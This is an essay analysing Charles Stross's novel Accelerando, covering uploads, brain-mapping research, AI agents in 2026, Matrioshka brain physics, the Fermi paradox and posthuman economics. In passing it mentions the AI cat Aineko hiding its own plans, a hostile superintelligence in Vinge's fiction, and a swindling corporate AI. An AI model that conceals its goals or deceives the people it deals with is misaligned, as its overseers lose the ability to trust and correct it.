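Manfred thinks both sides have defined the question too narrowly. He asks what happens legally to Franklin when the members stop running him, or when somebody leaves the group and later rejoins. He says people who had their heads frozen in the last century lost all their rights because the law did not recognise death as reversible. He wants a new definition of a person that covers conscious companies, people who leave group minds and revived uploads. He wants it soon because two radio signals from outside the solar system have persuaded him that aliens may be about to make contact. Alan agrees to consider a provisional framework, and the negotiation gets no further in "Tourist".

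### Many minds and no ruler

In the middle chapters the same trends continue on a much larger scale. According to the LessWrong post's summary of "Halo", Amber sets off an automated expansion of factories on Jupiter's moons, and the computronium made from their crust becomes an extension of her own mind. By comparison, her father's jacket held sixty-four small computing clusters. In "Router", the starship carries no biological people, which its uploaded crew seem to accept as normal. Stross introduces them in a simulated bar, where the room's colours shift towards violet at one end and red at the other to show how fast they are travelling.

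By the moment of maximum change, in the same chapter, the solar system has about ten billion humans, each with a billion software agents carrying information for them, or about 10^19 agents in total. Companies are also alive by then. The Vile Offspring, the posthuman minds that dominate the last third of the book, come out of this mixture, and the characters' insulting name for them implies a family connection. The LessWrong post notes that Stross deliberately leaves it unclear what goes on inside them, or whether they are conscious.

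In *Accelerando*, uploads, augmented people and automated companies compete with one another, and a growing supply of computing lets all of them become more complex. No single program clearly causes the change, whereas much writing about AI imagines one system that redesigns itself, becomes better at doing so and soon outstrips everyone else. Aineko is a possible exception, since it has its own plans and conceals them, but it does not build the new civilisation.

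A commenter on the LessWrong post contrasts this with Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which human explorers browse an ancient alien archive, believing they are being careful, and accidentally revive a hostile AI. It makes itself superintelligent and kills them. The commenter thinks abundant computing hardware carries society past human understanding in Stross, while a particular algorithm does so in Vinge.

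Another reader replied that Vinge's AI needs hardware too. His galaxy has zones with different physical laws, and the AI can wake only because the archive lies in a region that permits extremely powerful computing. The first commenter agreed that this was a fair point. Even so, the explorers were already in that region before the disaster, and would have been safe if they had left the archive shut. Similar restraint would not work in *Accelerando*. If Amber had declined to turn moons into computers, someone else would have done it, and the machines would have gone on multiplying.

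So far, real AI looks more like Stross's version, with several rival companies producing systems of broadly similar ability while buying all the computing power they can. But algorithms mattered too, since nearly all of today's language models build on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Competition and more hardware are common in new industries, so this part of the resemblance is not strong evidence of foresight on its own.

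### How close are real uploads?

The largest difference is that machine intelligence in the novel starts with scanned brains, while modern AI comes from training neural networks on huge quantities of text, images and code. Companies did this without first having to understand or copy a nervous system. The resulting language models can hold conversations, write programs and operate other software.

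The difference also weakens Manfred's legal argument. He can appeal to Franklin's self-interest because Franklin expects to become an upload himself. The same appeal would not work for language models, since hardly anyone expects to become one. Some legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

Stross based his lobsters on real biology. Laboratories have studied the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion for decades because it has only about thirty neurons and keeps producing its rhythm in a dish. In San Diego, Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living lobster cells and restored a rhythm that the cells had lost (*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, 2000). Their paper appeared after Stross says he wrote the story, though he may have known of earlier research.

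Brain emulation has moved slowly since then. In 1986, White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, simulations reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, such as crawling, but not the full range. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how the chemicals around them change their activity.

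The fruit fly is the most interesting comparison. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In the same year, Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working simulation with very simple model neurons. When they stimulated the cells that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other cells would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The prediction came from a whole brain's wiring, but the simulated neurons do not learn, and the model does not contain any particular fly's experience.

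A real lobster is usually said to have around 100,000 neurons, a hundredth of the number Franklin gives. If that count is right, biologists have already mapped a brain about the size of the first ones uploaded in the novel. They are still far from making a copy that wants to leave its laboratory, let alone one that could.

Scientists have mapped only pieces of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the animal's brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Manfred's forecast of human uploads within "a couple of years" proves wrong in the novel too. The narrator of "Tourist" admits that uploading is still not practical.

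### Agents in 2026

Readers who call the book prophetic are usually thinking of the glasses. In May 2026, eamag (2026) posted a link to the novel in a Hacker News thread, *Accelerando (2005)*, and a reader called SonnyTark replied that its prophecies were coming true. He compared Manfred's agents to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its user. Another reader wondered whether OpenClaw's name alluded to Stross's lobsters. A third thought it came from a pun on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is more likely.

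The comparison works well for everyday errands. An agent in 2026 can look up crime figures and foreign law, or find out who is behind a strange phone call, as Manfred's software does in "Lobsters". Many programmers now also leave much of their coding to agents. One sceptic in the thread objected that OpenClaw mostly produces dead-end experiments or destroys weeks of work, which may be true of OpenClaw but understates what agents in general can do.

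The idea predates *Accelerando*. In 1997 Bradley Rhodes of MIT described a "remembrance agent" for wearable computers, which continually showed wearers old notes relevant to what they were doing. Stross mostly made the relationship between agent and user more intimate. Manfred's agents hold his memories, adjust his desires and can carry on as him in his absence. No product on sale does this in the sense the novel intends.

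SonnyTark also connected the theft of the glasses with what is now called skill atrophy, the loss of abilities through disuse. Others in eamag's thread thought dependence on technology was nothing new. One said he could not survive without supermarkets and running water, and another, Stephen Cagle, recalled that he and his friends had lost the ability to use paper maps.

There is some evidence for the worry. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in about 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other things, such as their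 workload, may also have changed.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test, against 67% for those without one. The AI group learned less, which is a different problem from forgetting what they already knew.

Manfred's case differs from both results. His trouble begins within seconds and ends soon after he gets his glasses back, whereas a doctor whose skills have declined would need practice to recover. He has stored parts of his mind elsewhere and lost access to them. The nearest modern equivalent is probably someone who loses a phone that held all their passwords, addresses and appointments. The general warning about dependence applies to many technologies, including several older than the novel.

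Some smaller details match more closely. The lobsters learn to talk by training a neural network on television programmes, and then worry that hidden marks in the material could get them sued for copyright infringement. Language models learn more from text than from television, but the legal worry was well founded. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. I doubt many other stories from 2001 connected training a neural network with copyright. Manfred also suggests that the lobsters post copies of themselves on file-sharing networks so that nobody can delete them, and they refuse in alarm because they are "not open source". Today developers, rather than the models themselves, argue in much the same way about whether to release the models.

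The companies in "Troubadour" are another fairly specific case. When a lawyer rings Manfred about one of them, he replies that its president, secretary and chair are all other companies, and that its regulations are written in the programming language Python. A reader in eamag's thread called this an eerily accurate prediction of smart contracts, which are agreements that run as programs, and of the organisations since built from them. Stross may well have drawn on earlier work. The computer scientist Nick Szabo had written about smart contracts in 1996 in the extropian movement's magazine, *Extropy*, and Stross belonged to the movement's mailing list.

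SonnyTark also thought that automated litigation was on its way, with AI courts handing down verdicts in milliseconds. He was writing from memory, and the courts in "Troubadour" are slow, which the story's joke depends on. Other readers answered that real courts can punish people who bring frivolous cases, and that lawyers had already got into trouble for filing AI-invented material. One of them found a closer match to SonnyTark's version in the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside the courts and now offers an AI arbitrator. It began with construction cases decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator still reviews each decision.

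## What is a Matrioshka brain, and why does it not spread to other stars?

A Matrioshka brain is a computer made of nested shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls, and in "Nightfall" Amber describes the structure to Sadeq as a Russian doll made out of Dyson spheres. The idea of a Dyson sphere comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with orbiting structures to catch nearly all of its light.

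The futurist Robert Bradbury thought of nesting the shells. According to *Robert J. Bradbury* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he introduced the idea in late 1997, during discussions of planet-sized computers called Jupiter brains, and had a detailed manuscript by July 1999, about three years before "Router" appeared in *Asimov's*. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) warned readers that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper and that they should believe it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate. Still, he argued that such brains were bound to appear sooner or later in any universe old enough for advanced civilisations to develop.

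### Heat and distance

The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with the energy and gives it off again as heat. A second shell, farther out, runs on that heat and gives off its own, and so on outwards. Each shell has to be cooler than the one inside it, because a machine can get useful work out of heat only by letting it flow to somewhere colder. The last shell has to radiate as much power into space as the star supplies, or the whole structure would keep getting hotter. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* describes the process as repeating until all the energy is exhausted, which isn't quite right.

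Bradbury also seems to have written *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message to the Extropians mailing list that links to his diagrams. It explains that each shell orbits as close to the star as it can without melting, to shorten the distance signals travel between computers. The possible materials range from titanium carbide and diamond to silicon and superconductors. Colder shells need much more material to radiate their heat. Halving a shell's temperature requires sixteen times the surface area, which puts the shell four times as far from the star. Brains around neighbouring stars would also pollute each other with waste heat.

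Amber's version has inner layers close to the melting point of iron and outer ones as cold as liquid nitrogen, about 77 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Around the Sun, a shell at that outer temperature would have a radius some 26 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would put it between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. In his work on planet-sized computers, the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg explains that a compact machine is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, and that spreading it out makes cooling easier but lengthens signal delays.

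### Can the Sun power it?

In "Router", Stross gives the unfinished shells a computing power of 10^42 MIPS, or 10^48 instructions a second. That figure can be checked against a limit set by physics.

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit of information always takes some energy. Erasing means setting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. Afterwards the cell no longer shows which value it held, and the missing information has to leave the machine as heat. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

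The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts (joules per second). Divided by the energy needed for one erasure, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second. Even if every instruction erased only one bit, the novel's total would be between seven and eight times too high. An ordinary processor typically overwrites 64 bits when it adds two 64-bit numbers, and at that rate the total would be nearly five hundred times too high.

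Nesting does not solve this, even though each shell reuses heat from the one inside it. Each shell can turn only part of the heat it receives into useful work, and the hot inner shells use more energy for every bit they erase. The total computation therefore depends almost entirely on the temperature of the outermost shell.

Colder shells therefore raise the limit. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, it is about 5 × 10^47 erasures a second, half of what the novel's brain would need if each instruction erased one bit. To reach the full 10^48, the outer shell would have to be at about 40 kelvin. It would then be nearly a hundred times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and a signal from the centre would take more than thirteen hours to reach it.

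The other way to avoid this limit is reversible computing, in which a machine never discards information and so could run every step backwards. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed how this could work. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then undoes the calculation, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Landauer's limit does not apply to those steps. A real machine would still have to use energy to correct errors and clear out old answers, and it would probably have to run slowly to keep its other energy losses down.

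Another possibility is that Stross wrote "MIPS" where he meant single instructions, as the figures in "Troubadour" suggest. In that case, the Sun could power about 130,000 erasures for each instruction.

Existing computers are far below all of these limits. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), a short paper in an undergraduate physics journal, puts the structure's computing power at 9 × 10^18 times that of Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest supercomputer. TaihuLight managed about 10^17 calculations a second, so the total is roughly 10^36, a trillionth of Stross's figure. The paper also concludes that building a Matrioshka brain would take more resources than are currently available.

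### Mercury first

The machines in the novel begin with Mercury, which has weak gravity and plenty of sunlight. Crab-like robots cover its surface with solar cells and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Next, the builders wind superconducting loops around Venus's equator to make the planet spin faster, presumably so that pieces are easier to throw off. By "Nightfall", Venus is an expanding cloud of debris.

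*Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* collects the later bulletins, which report further demolition. In "Curator", Mars and the Moon are being dismantled. By "Elector", Mars and the asteroids are gone and the Moon is a polished silver ball. The narrator is inconsistent about Mercury, which has vanished completely in "Router" but is only "well on the way to disintegration" about thirty years later.

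This order matches the energy needed to dismantle each planet. Taking a planet apart means lifting all of its material against its own gravity, and treating each planet as a uniform ball gives a rough minimum for the work. With the Sun's whole output, Mercury would take less than an hour and a half, Venus about five days and Jupiter about 170 years. The narrator of "Curator" says that putting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with all of the Sun's energy, which is about right. The bulletin allows thousands of years for the gas giants, presumably because the brain needs most of the power for thinking.

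Earth lasts longer than the other rocky planets. In "Router" the shells leave a gap around the plane of the planets' orbits, so sunlight still reaches Earth, and in "Curator" the narrator compares it to a picturesque old building left standing in an industrial park. Sparing Earth leaves about half of the building material inside the asteroid belt unused, because it weighs slightly more than Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon put together. By "Elector" the growing shells have dimmed its sunlight and space elevators are carrying its matter away. In "Survivor" the narrator mentions in passing that Earth has been gone for some time.

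The builders want room for more minds. Amber reports her father's estimate that the solar system could hold a hundred billion times as many uploads as Earth has inhabitants. With ten billion people on Earth, that makes 10^21 minds, and the Sun's output would give each about 380 kilowatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Amber is right to call the estimate conservative, at least as far as energy is concerned.

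### Why nobody visits

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked why, if advanced civilisations were common, none had come here. Sadeq is thinking about this question, known as the Fermi paradox, when the reader meets him in "Nightfall". Earlier, in "Router", Pierre, another member of Amber's crew, finds what he thinks is the outline of an answer.

The alien router is one of a vast number of self-copying routers that orbit most of the brown dwarfs in the galaxy. Wormholes, or short cuts through space, carry data between them. This router has four, and Pierre works out that they handle about a trillion times as much data as the ship's link with home, but he still considers them slow for the minds on the other side. For one of those minds, moving through a wormhole would be like downloading yourself into a fruit fly. Travelling by ship is no better, because no ship could carry enough computronium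 to run such a mind. The minds can talk to their neighbours, but they could not visit them without leaving nearly all of themselves behind.

The delay would put them off too. Light takes 499 seconds to travel between the Sun and the Earth, which is about 16 years for a mind running a million times faster than ours. A question and its reply would take 32 years, almost exactly one of the novel's gigaseconds. Such a mind would notice a one-second pause when talking to someone 300 metres away. The router, three light years from home, would be three million years away at the speed of light. This is only a little faster than the minds Stross describes, since the fastest uploads in "Nightfall" have lived through about a million years by the 2050s.

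A civilisation of fast minds therefore has good reasons to pack itself tightly around its own star. This explains why no one visits, but not why no one on Earth has noticed such civilisations. Bradbury wrote, as Big Think quotes him, that a Matrioshka brain would make its star "essentially invisible at visible wavelengths". It would still give off all the star's power as infrared, which astronomers look for. In *Project Hephaistos – II* (2024), Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars for unexplained infrared and found seven candidates. Other astronomers soon found radio sources, probably dusty background galaxies, close to three of them. Such a search would miss very cold shells, but it gives no support to the idea that Matrioshka brains are the usual fate of intelligent life.

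### The ruin behind the router

Amber and her crew send copies of themselves through the router and wake up in a decaying Matrioshka brain. A ghostly official tells Amber that she is eighty thousand light years from home and has been dead for nearly a third of a million years. But the cat Aineko says they are about sixteen light years from home and arrived eighteen minutes ago.

Pierre has learned about the structure from an old chatbot, which he doesn't entirely trust. The brain is half a light-hour across and four hundred times as massive as the Earth, and it consists of separate pieces no bigger than a fist. It has outlived its original star and now floats a third of a light year from a pair of other stars, drawing power from orbiting lasers the size of Jupiter.

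Stross's numbers are plausible. The Sun's planets weigh about 447 times as much as the Earth, so a brain built from all the planets in a system like ours would weigh roughly four hundred Earths. If a shell that size gave off as much power as the Sun, it would be at about room temperature. It is much smaller and warmer than Amber's definition would suggest, which suits minds that care more about avoiding delay than about saving energy. Even so, to a mind running a million times faster than ours, a signal would seem to take 57 years to cross it. Pierre says that anyone who moves too far away needs ages to catch up on the gossip.

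The crew finds nobody there who could have built it. The inhabitants include self-running companies, which use captured visitors as money, and the Wunch, a loose coalition from several worlds. The Wunch had earlier met the ship at the router disguised as giant lobsters and tried to take it over. Boris, a crew member, compares them to the people at home who reject uploading. He thinks the Wunch woke up one day to find that everyone cleverer had gone, and started playing with whatever was left. Su Ang points out that many of the brain's inhabitants are only about as complex as humans, and takes this as proof that the builders are gone. The inhabitants are also easy to cheat, and Amber gets the crew out by selling the companies a supposed human civilisation that is really a simulation of Iran with Wunch moving into the empty bodies.

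Scavengers can live there because the lasers still supply power, the simulations still run and the link to other routers still works. This suggests that the builders didn't die out from a lack of energy or a failure of their machines. Su Ang thinks they became too specialised to live anywhere else. Pierre suspects that they joined the galactic network like a poor tribe meeting a rich empire, and traded away their own minds for foreign luxuries until only the companies remained, though he admits that this is idle speculation. Amber then wonders if some early corporate predator built the whole network to attract victims. If Pierre is right about the luxuries, a brain that never connected to the network might have survived.

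In "Survivor", the narrator describes space as littered with burnt-out Matrioshka brains whose civilisations stayed close to their home stars and suffered "informational collapse". The term fits the ruin in "Nightfall" but does little to explain it.

### Would one exception be enough?

After ruling out slow ships, Pierre says "Unless" and turns back to his work, leaving his answer to the Fermi paradox unfinished. He may have been about to notice that nobody has to send a whole mind. A small machine that could copy itself would be enough to start turning another star's planets into computronium.

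The LessWrong post objects that even if most civilisations stay at home, it takes only one expansionist, or "grabby", civilisation to put all the matter within reach under attack, including the brown dwarfs where the novel's surviving humans live.

Another reader replied that leaving is never worthwhile for anyone inside the posthuman economy. By the time a probe reached another star, that economy would have changed a billion times over, and whatever the probe was sent to get might be worthless. Even a short absence could be ruinous, as Amber's expedition finds. This reader called the result a crab bucket, after the belief that crabs in a bucket pull back any that try to climb out.

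The same reader did not believe the argument, though. Even if every trader cares only about the very near future, one contract could depend on the value of a slightly later one, and so on, until the last contract in the chain gives its owner a claim on the distant star. People plant oak trees that they won't live to fell in a similar way. A young wood has a price today because each buyer expects to be able to sell it to another. The reader noted that, for the same reason, making an AI short-sighted would not be enough to make it safe.

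A chain like that would have to be very long. If a probe needed forty years to reach a star and produce something, a mind running a million times faster than ours would experience the wait as forty million years. Suppose the claim changed hands once in each of those years, with a one-in-a-million chance of default each time. The chance that no one defaulted would be about four in a billion billion. The risk of each default would probably be higher than one in a million in an economy whose rules keep changing.

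But the probe would need very little material. Amber's starship and its sail weigh about a hundred kilograms, while a planetary system like ours contains more than 10^27 kilograms, over 10^25 times as much. Sending the probe would be worthwhile even at those odds. This rough estimate leaves out what the hundred kilograms could do at home in the meantime, which could be a great deal while computing power is still doubling every few months. Once every planet has become computronium, though, growth at home has to slow down, and other stars are the main source of new material. The claim that leaving is never worthwhile is therefore most convincing during the period of rapid growth and weaker afterwards.

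Minds might also leave for reasons other than profit. The compiler suggested that some might behave like the Pilgrims and prefer ruling a small empire to living in the slums of a giant brain. The novel's lobsters, for example, had themselves transmitted into interstellar space because they wanted to get away. A third reader pointed out that in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superintelligences also gain nothing by consuming everything around them, and most leave lesser minds alone. One that ignores the usual incentives causes the disaster in that book.

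Other parts of *Accelerando* also count against the idea that nobody expands. At the end of "Nightfall", the ship flies home on laser light bought near another star and sent through the router, so distant energy can reach a customer. In "Survivor", the narrator mentions galaxy-sized intelligences, which must have spread at some point. Humans in that chapter have learned to make new wormholes and have filled a brown dwarf system within about ten gigaseconds, roughly 300 years. The evidence about these humans may be unreliable, because Stross told the LessWrong readers that the survivors in the final chapter are simulations run by Aineko. He did not comment on the argument about expansion.

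The objection seems right. Stross gives good reasons why most fast minds would stay close to their own star, but his answer to the Fermi paradox works only if all of them do so for billions of years. The router network is an exception, because somebody built a self-copying machine and sent it to most of the galaxy's brown dwarfs. That machine leaves the planets of ordinary stars alone, but nothing in the novel beyond Amber's guess about a trap explains why the next one would do the same.

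## How does the posthuman economy work, and why can humans not take part?

The economy changes twice in *Accelerando*. In the 2010s Manfred lives on gifts and favours, while the rest of the world still runs on money. Over the next few decades companies learn to manage themselves and then become conscious. By the 2070s the minds in the inner solar system trade under a system called Economics 2.0, which nobody with an ordinary human brain can take part in.

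### Living on favours

The novel calls Manfred's way of life agalmic, from the Greek *agalma*, a pleasing gift. Robert Levin, who founded the chat network Freenode, had used "agalmics" in the late 1990s for the study of goods that are not scarce. Someone who gives away a copy of a program still has the program, and so loses very little by sharing it. Stross extends this idea to inventions. In "Lobsters" Manfred patents his ideas so that nobody else can restrict their use, then signs the rights over to a foundation. One patent covers the use of genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select variations) to patent every possible version of an invention at once.

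Manfred lives on favours from the people he helps. A consumer protection group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, a Scottish band pays for his public transport, and six airlines let him travel as if he worked for them. When he tries to buy Pamela a present, the shop won't take his money because it still owes him a favour for expert testimony he once gave in a lawsuit.

By "Troubadour" these favours look more like a currency. Reputations trade on an exchange, and Manfred's stands about thirty points above IBM's. He expects to lose ten points in payment to a service that reroutes luggage anonymously, but he loses twenty in two hours because of a panic across the whole reputation market. So he has escaped cash but is still exposed to bubbles and crashes.

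Manfred's friend Gianni compares him to a medieval troubadour who has found favour with the aristocracy. Manfred gives his work freely and carries his means of production in his head. Gianni is explaining why most people cannot understand how Manfred lives. The comparison also suggests why they could not copy him, since he depends on patrons with a surplus to share and on people who do ordinary work, such as cleaning his hotel suite.

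In "Lobsters", Pamela objects on behalf of people who have nothing to offer in return. She presents Manfred with a tax estimate of $12,362,916.51, almost exactly what he would owe if he came home and ran a company. The government needs the money for pensioners. Manfred thinks scarcity will end within a decade, but a seventy-year-old who cannot pay for heating needs help before then, and is unlikely to have done a favour that a multinational would repay.

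### Companies without people

Automated companies are already avoiding tax in "Lobsters". The American government has broken up Microsoft, and the resulting companies have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so fast that a company no longer exists by the time its tax demand arrives, though the same staff are still writing the same software in Mumbai.

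Manfred builds something similar in "Troubadour". Each of his companies has three other companies as directors and is a director of three more. Each runs a script that determines what it does and which orders it passes on. Together the companies work like a large computer, which Manfred wants to use for central planning.

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planning could not work, because without market prices nobody can tell which use of a resource is most valuable. Manfred believes his network can do the calculation better than a market. Gianni, a former professor of Marxist economics, agrees that computers could in principle replace the market, but he does not want them to. He argues that people dislike taking orders even when the orders are good for them, and that companies that directed human beings would have "enslaved people to an abstract machine". Manfred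 replies that the market is an abstract machine too.

Gianni would prefer to take things out of the economy altogether. He points out that nobody pays for air, and he thinks uploaded minds should not have to pay for processor time either. Manfred accepts the aim. But he expects humans to be "obsolete as economic units" within a couple more decades, and he hopes to make everyone rich before then.

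Gianni also suggests using the companies to protect music. Manfred owns the rights to many old recordings, which he acquired when their publishers went bankrupt. He signs these over to the network, where each song's rights move to a new company about every fifty milliseconds. Pamela's lawyer is by then filing a lawsuit every sixteen seconds, so the rights to a song would change hands 320 times between suits. Manfred gives Pamela his share of the profits as a divorce settlement. On paper it is worth over a billion dollars, but the gangsters who now run the record industry will let her sell the music only through them, and he has already put free copies online.

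A real court would probably spend less time on this than Pamela's lawyer does. Judges can order the person behind a group of shell companies to stop, and they can freeze the whole group at once. Company law also makes such schemes harder. Delaware requires all directors to be human, and Britain has required at least one human director per company since 2008. When "Troubadour" appeared in 2001, a British company's board could still consist entirely of other companies. A similar loophole may remain in some American states. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that their rules for limited liability companies would let a person set one up under the control of software and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members.

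In the novel these structures slowly turn into minds. At the start of "Troubadour", Manfred thinks automated companies do not understand death, which makes them bad at dealing with the humans they "graze on". By "Nightfall", in the 2050s, the narrator describes corporate predators on the network as a new family of species that evolved from business law and brain-like computing. By then Amber has seen what self-running companies did to the civilisation behind the alien router, and she wonders if its builders realised they were only "a stepping-stone in the evolution of corporate instruments".

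The definition of wealth also changes. A bulletin in "Halo" reports that in the 2030s gold and other inert matter lose value, while data storage and structures that can process data become more expensive. In a bulletin in "Router", a decade later, cheap anti-ageing treatments help destroy the insurance industry. Humans still understand the markets in both bulletins, although those who understand them best are already heavily augmented.

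### How Amber sold herself

The novel's most detailed piece of financial engineering is Amber's escape from her mother, Pamela, in "Halo". As a child, Amber cannot divorce Pamela, and her father, Manfred, has no parental rights. So he designs a company in Yemen that exists only to own slaves, and Annette sends Amber the paperwork in a birthday parcel.

Amber sells herself to this company, which becomes legally responsible for her actions and her upkeep. A chain of other companies, spread over several jurisdictions, owns the first one. At the far end is a trust fund of which Amber is the main beneficiary. She will take full control when she comes of age and can then cancel the slave contract. Meanwhile, the trust supervises the company that owns her, and the company takes her orders. On paper she is property, but in practice she is free. (Yemen abolished slavery in 1962, so the scheme depends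 on a law that Stross invented.)

Pamela exploits a weak point in this arrangement by converting to a branch of Shia Islam in which a child can inherit the faith from its mother. This makes Amber a Muslim slave under Yemeni law, where the legality of enslaving Muslims is doubtful, and makes the nearest imam, Sadeq, responsible for her welfare. If Amber denies that she is a Muslim, her contract ends and Pamela gets her back. Arguing that the contract was never valid because she signed it in the United States would have the same result. If she accepts her new religion, she has to obey the imam, and her mother chooses her chaperone.

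Monica, who is running Bob Franklin's mind at the time, tells Amber to think like her father, and Amber asks how to get a new jurisdiction. With the Franklin trust's money, she settles a small rock near Jupiter, declares herself queen and starts selling legal services. Disputes between worlds take minutes but travel takes months, so settlers can agree to her rulings first and worry about enforcement when they are "close enough to touch". Sadeq eventually rules in her favour because Pamela's motive is "polluted".

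Amber wins because she can afford to move the dispute to a place where her mother's tools do not work. She doesn't have to understand every clause for the trust to work in her interest. The documents puzzle her even with software agents that can read whole libraries of trade law, and the narrator remarks that "the bottleneck is comprehension". Her case is a possible counterexample to the novel's later claim that humans cannot take part in an economy they do not understand.

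### What is Economics 2.0?

Economics 2.0 first appears in the opening bulletin of "Curator", set in the 2070s. The last great trading empire, run from Hong Kong, has collapsed along with capitalism. The narrator says that "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms", collectively called Economics 2.0, have made both obsolete.

A later passage gives the cat Aineko's understanding of how a trade works. Ordinary money puts one layer between the things people exchange. A baker can sell bread for coins and buy shoes with them without meeting a cobbler who wants bread. Options add further layers, because they are claims on future trades. Economics 2.0 replaces these layers with a structure built from the traders' desires and the value each would experience. The cat thinks this makes every such deal untrustworthy.

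This may explain why humans cannot join. Someone buying a cabbage at a market stall needs to know its price but nothing about the seller's inner life. If the terms of a trade depend on the inner lives of both parties, each has to model the other, and a human brain would have to model something millions of times larger than itself. In the novel, entry requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", which on this reading would mean enlarging or rearranging a mind until it could do such modelling. This is partly guesswork, because Stross says little about what the surgery removes and never follows a trade in Economics 2.0 from offer to payment, as he does with Manfred's music.

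The reviewer in Call to Reason's *A Book*, writing during the subprime mortgage crisis, did not accept that Economics 2.0 had to be beyond human understanding. He argued that City and Wall Street finance also looks arcane to outsiders, but with enough effort anyone can understand even a collateralised debt obligation, a security made by bundling loans.

One possible reason humans cannot take part is that they think too slowly. In the year a person might spend learning the economy's rules, a mind running a million times faster could use them for what it experiences as a million years and then abandon them. The mortgage crisis also supports the novel more than the reviewer allows, because many professional investors bought mortgage securities without understanding them and found out too late what they owned.

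Humans might still be able to take part without understanding the system, but they would need to be able to tell when an agent was cheating them. Amber profited from a trust she could barely follow, and people today hand their pensions to fund managers whose methods they never examine. Courts and auditors do much of the checking for today's clients. A human who hired a posthuman broker would also need a posthuman auditor, and would be no better able to check the auditor than the broker.

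### Why Amber comes home bankrupt

At the start of "Curator", Sirhan looks forward to seeing how his mother reacts to the news that she is bankrupt. Her ship is approaching Saturn, and its crew cannot understand why nobody will supply power for the propulsion lasers on credit. Sirhan has already decided that everything she owns belongs to him.

Her absence alone would ruin her. In "Troubadour" Gianni expects the economy to grow by more than 20% a year. The voyage lasts roughly thirty years by clocks at home, and in that time 20% annual growth would make the economy 237 times larger. If her fortune stayed the same, her share of the economy would fall to a 237th of what it had been. If the economy doubled every 231 days, as computing does in "Halo", her share would fall to about one 190-trillionth of what it had been. A change of system might also make her property worthless, as happens to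 old banknotes when a government replaces its currency.

Debts would grow in the same way, by the clock at home rather than the ship's. In "Router" the cat says that two million seconds on the ship will be five or six million at home. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (1978), a joke paper with real economics in it by the economist Paul Krugman, concludes that interest on goods in transit should follow the clocks on the planets rather than those on the ship, because a trader could have invested the money at home instead. By the ship's clock, a borrower on the *Field Circus* would therefore owe interest at nearly three times the agreed rate.

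Krugman had no connection with the novel when he wrote this, although he and Stross appeared together at the World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal in 2009.

### The Slug and the bailiffs

Amber brings home one useful thing, an alien corporation called the Slug that is also a confidence trick. The narrator calls it a "rogue corporate instrument", and it is among the passengers on her ship at the end of "Nightfall". It has helped the crew control the router's laser, but Pierre does not trust it in the ship's open simulations and tells Amber he hopes she will never have to use it. When the ship nears Saturn in "Curator", she is spending all her time with it behind locked access controls.

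She does have to use it against the bailiffs who come to collect the crew's debts. She cannot understand the system they represent, or beat it by trading honestly. The Slug comes from the ruins of an older and larger economy, where it had to deal with the surviving companies, and nothing like it has appeared in Economics 2.0 before.

A swindler is a sensible weapon against traders who base their deals on each other's desires, because a party that can fake its wants can sell them almost anything. Part Three of the novel begins with a line usually credited to the showman P. T. Barnum, "There's a sucker born every minute", which seems to apply to posthumans as well.

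By the chapter "Elector", the narrator reports that the Slug's arrival has forced Economics 2.0 into an arms race. The system has changed so much that only its name survives, as shorthand for dealings that humans do not understand. The disruption does not let humans back in, and whatever replaces the system is even stranger to them.

### Would there be no work for humans?

Economists usually answer fears about superior competitors with comparative advantage, an idea that the British economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one still has to choose how to spend its time. This suggests that the novel's posthuman minds should have some use for human labour.

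Suppose that a person and a machine mind each run on 100 watts, and that each can spend the day proving theorems or writing songs, with these invented results. The wattage is about right for a person, since 2,000 kilocalories of food a day comes to 97 watts.

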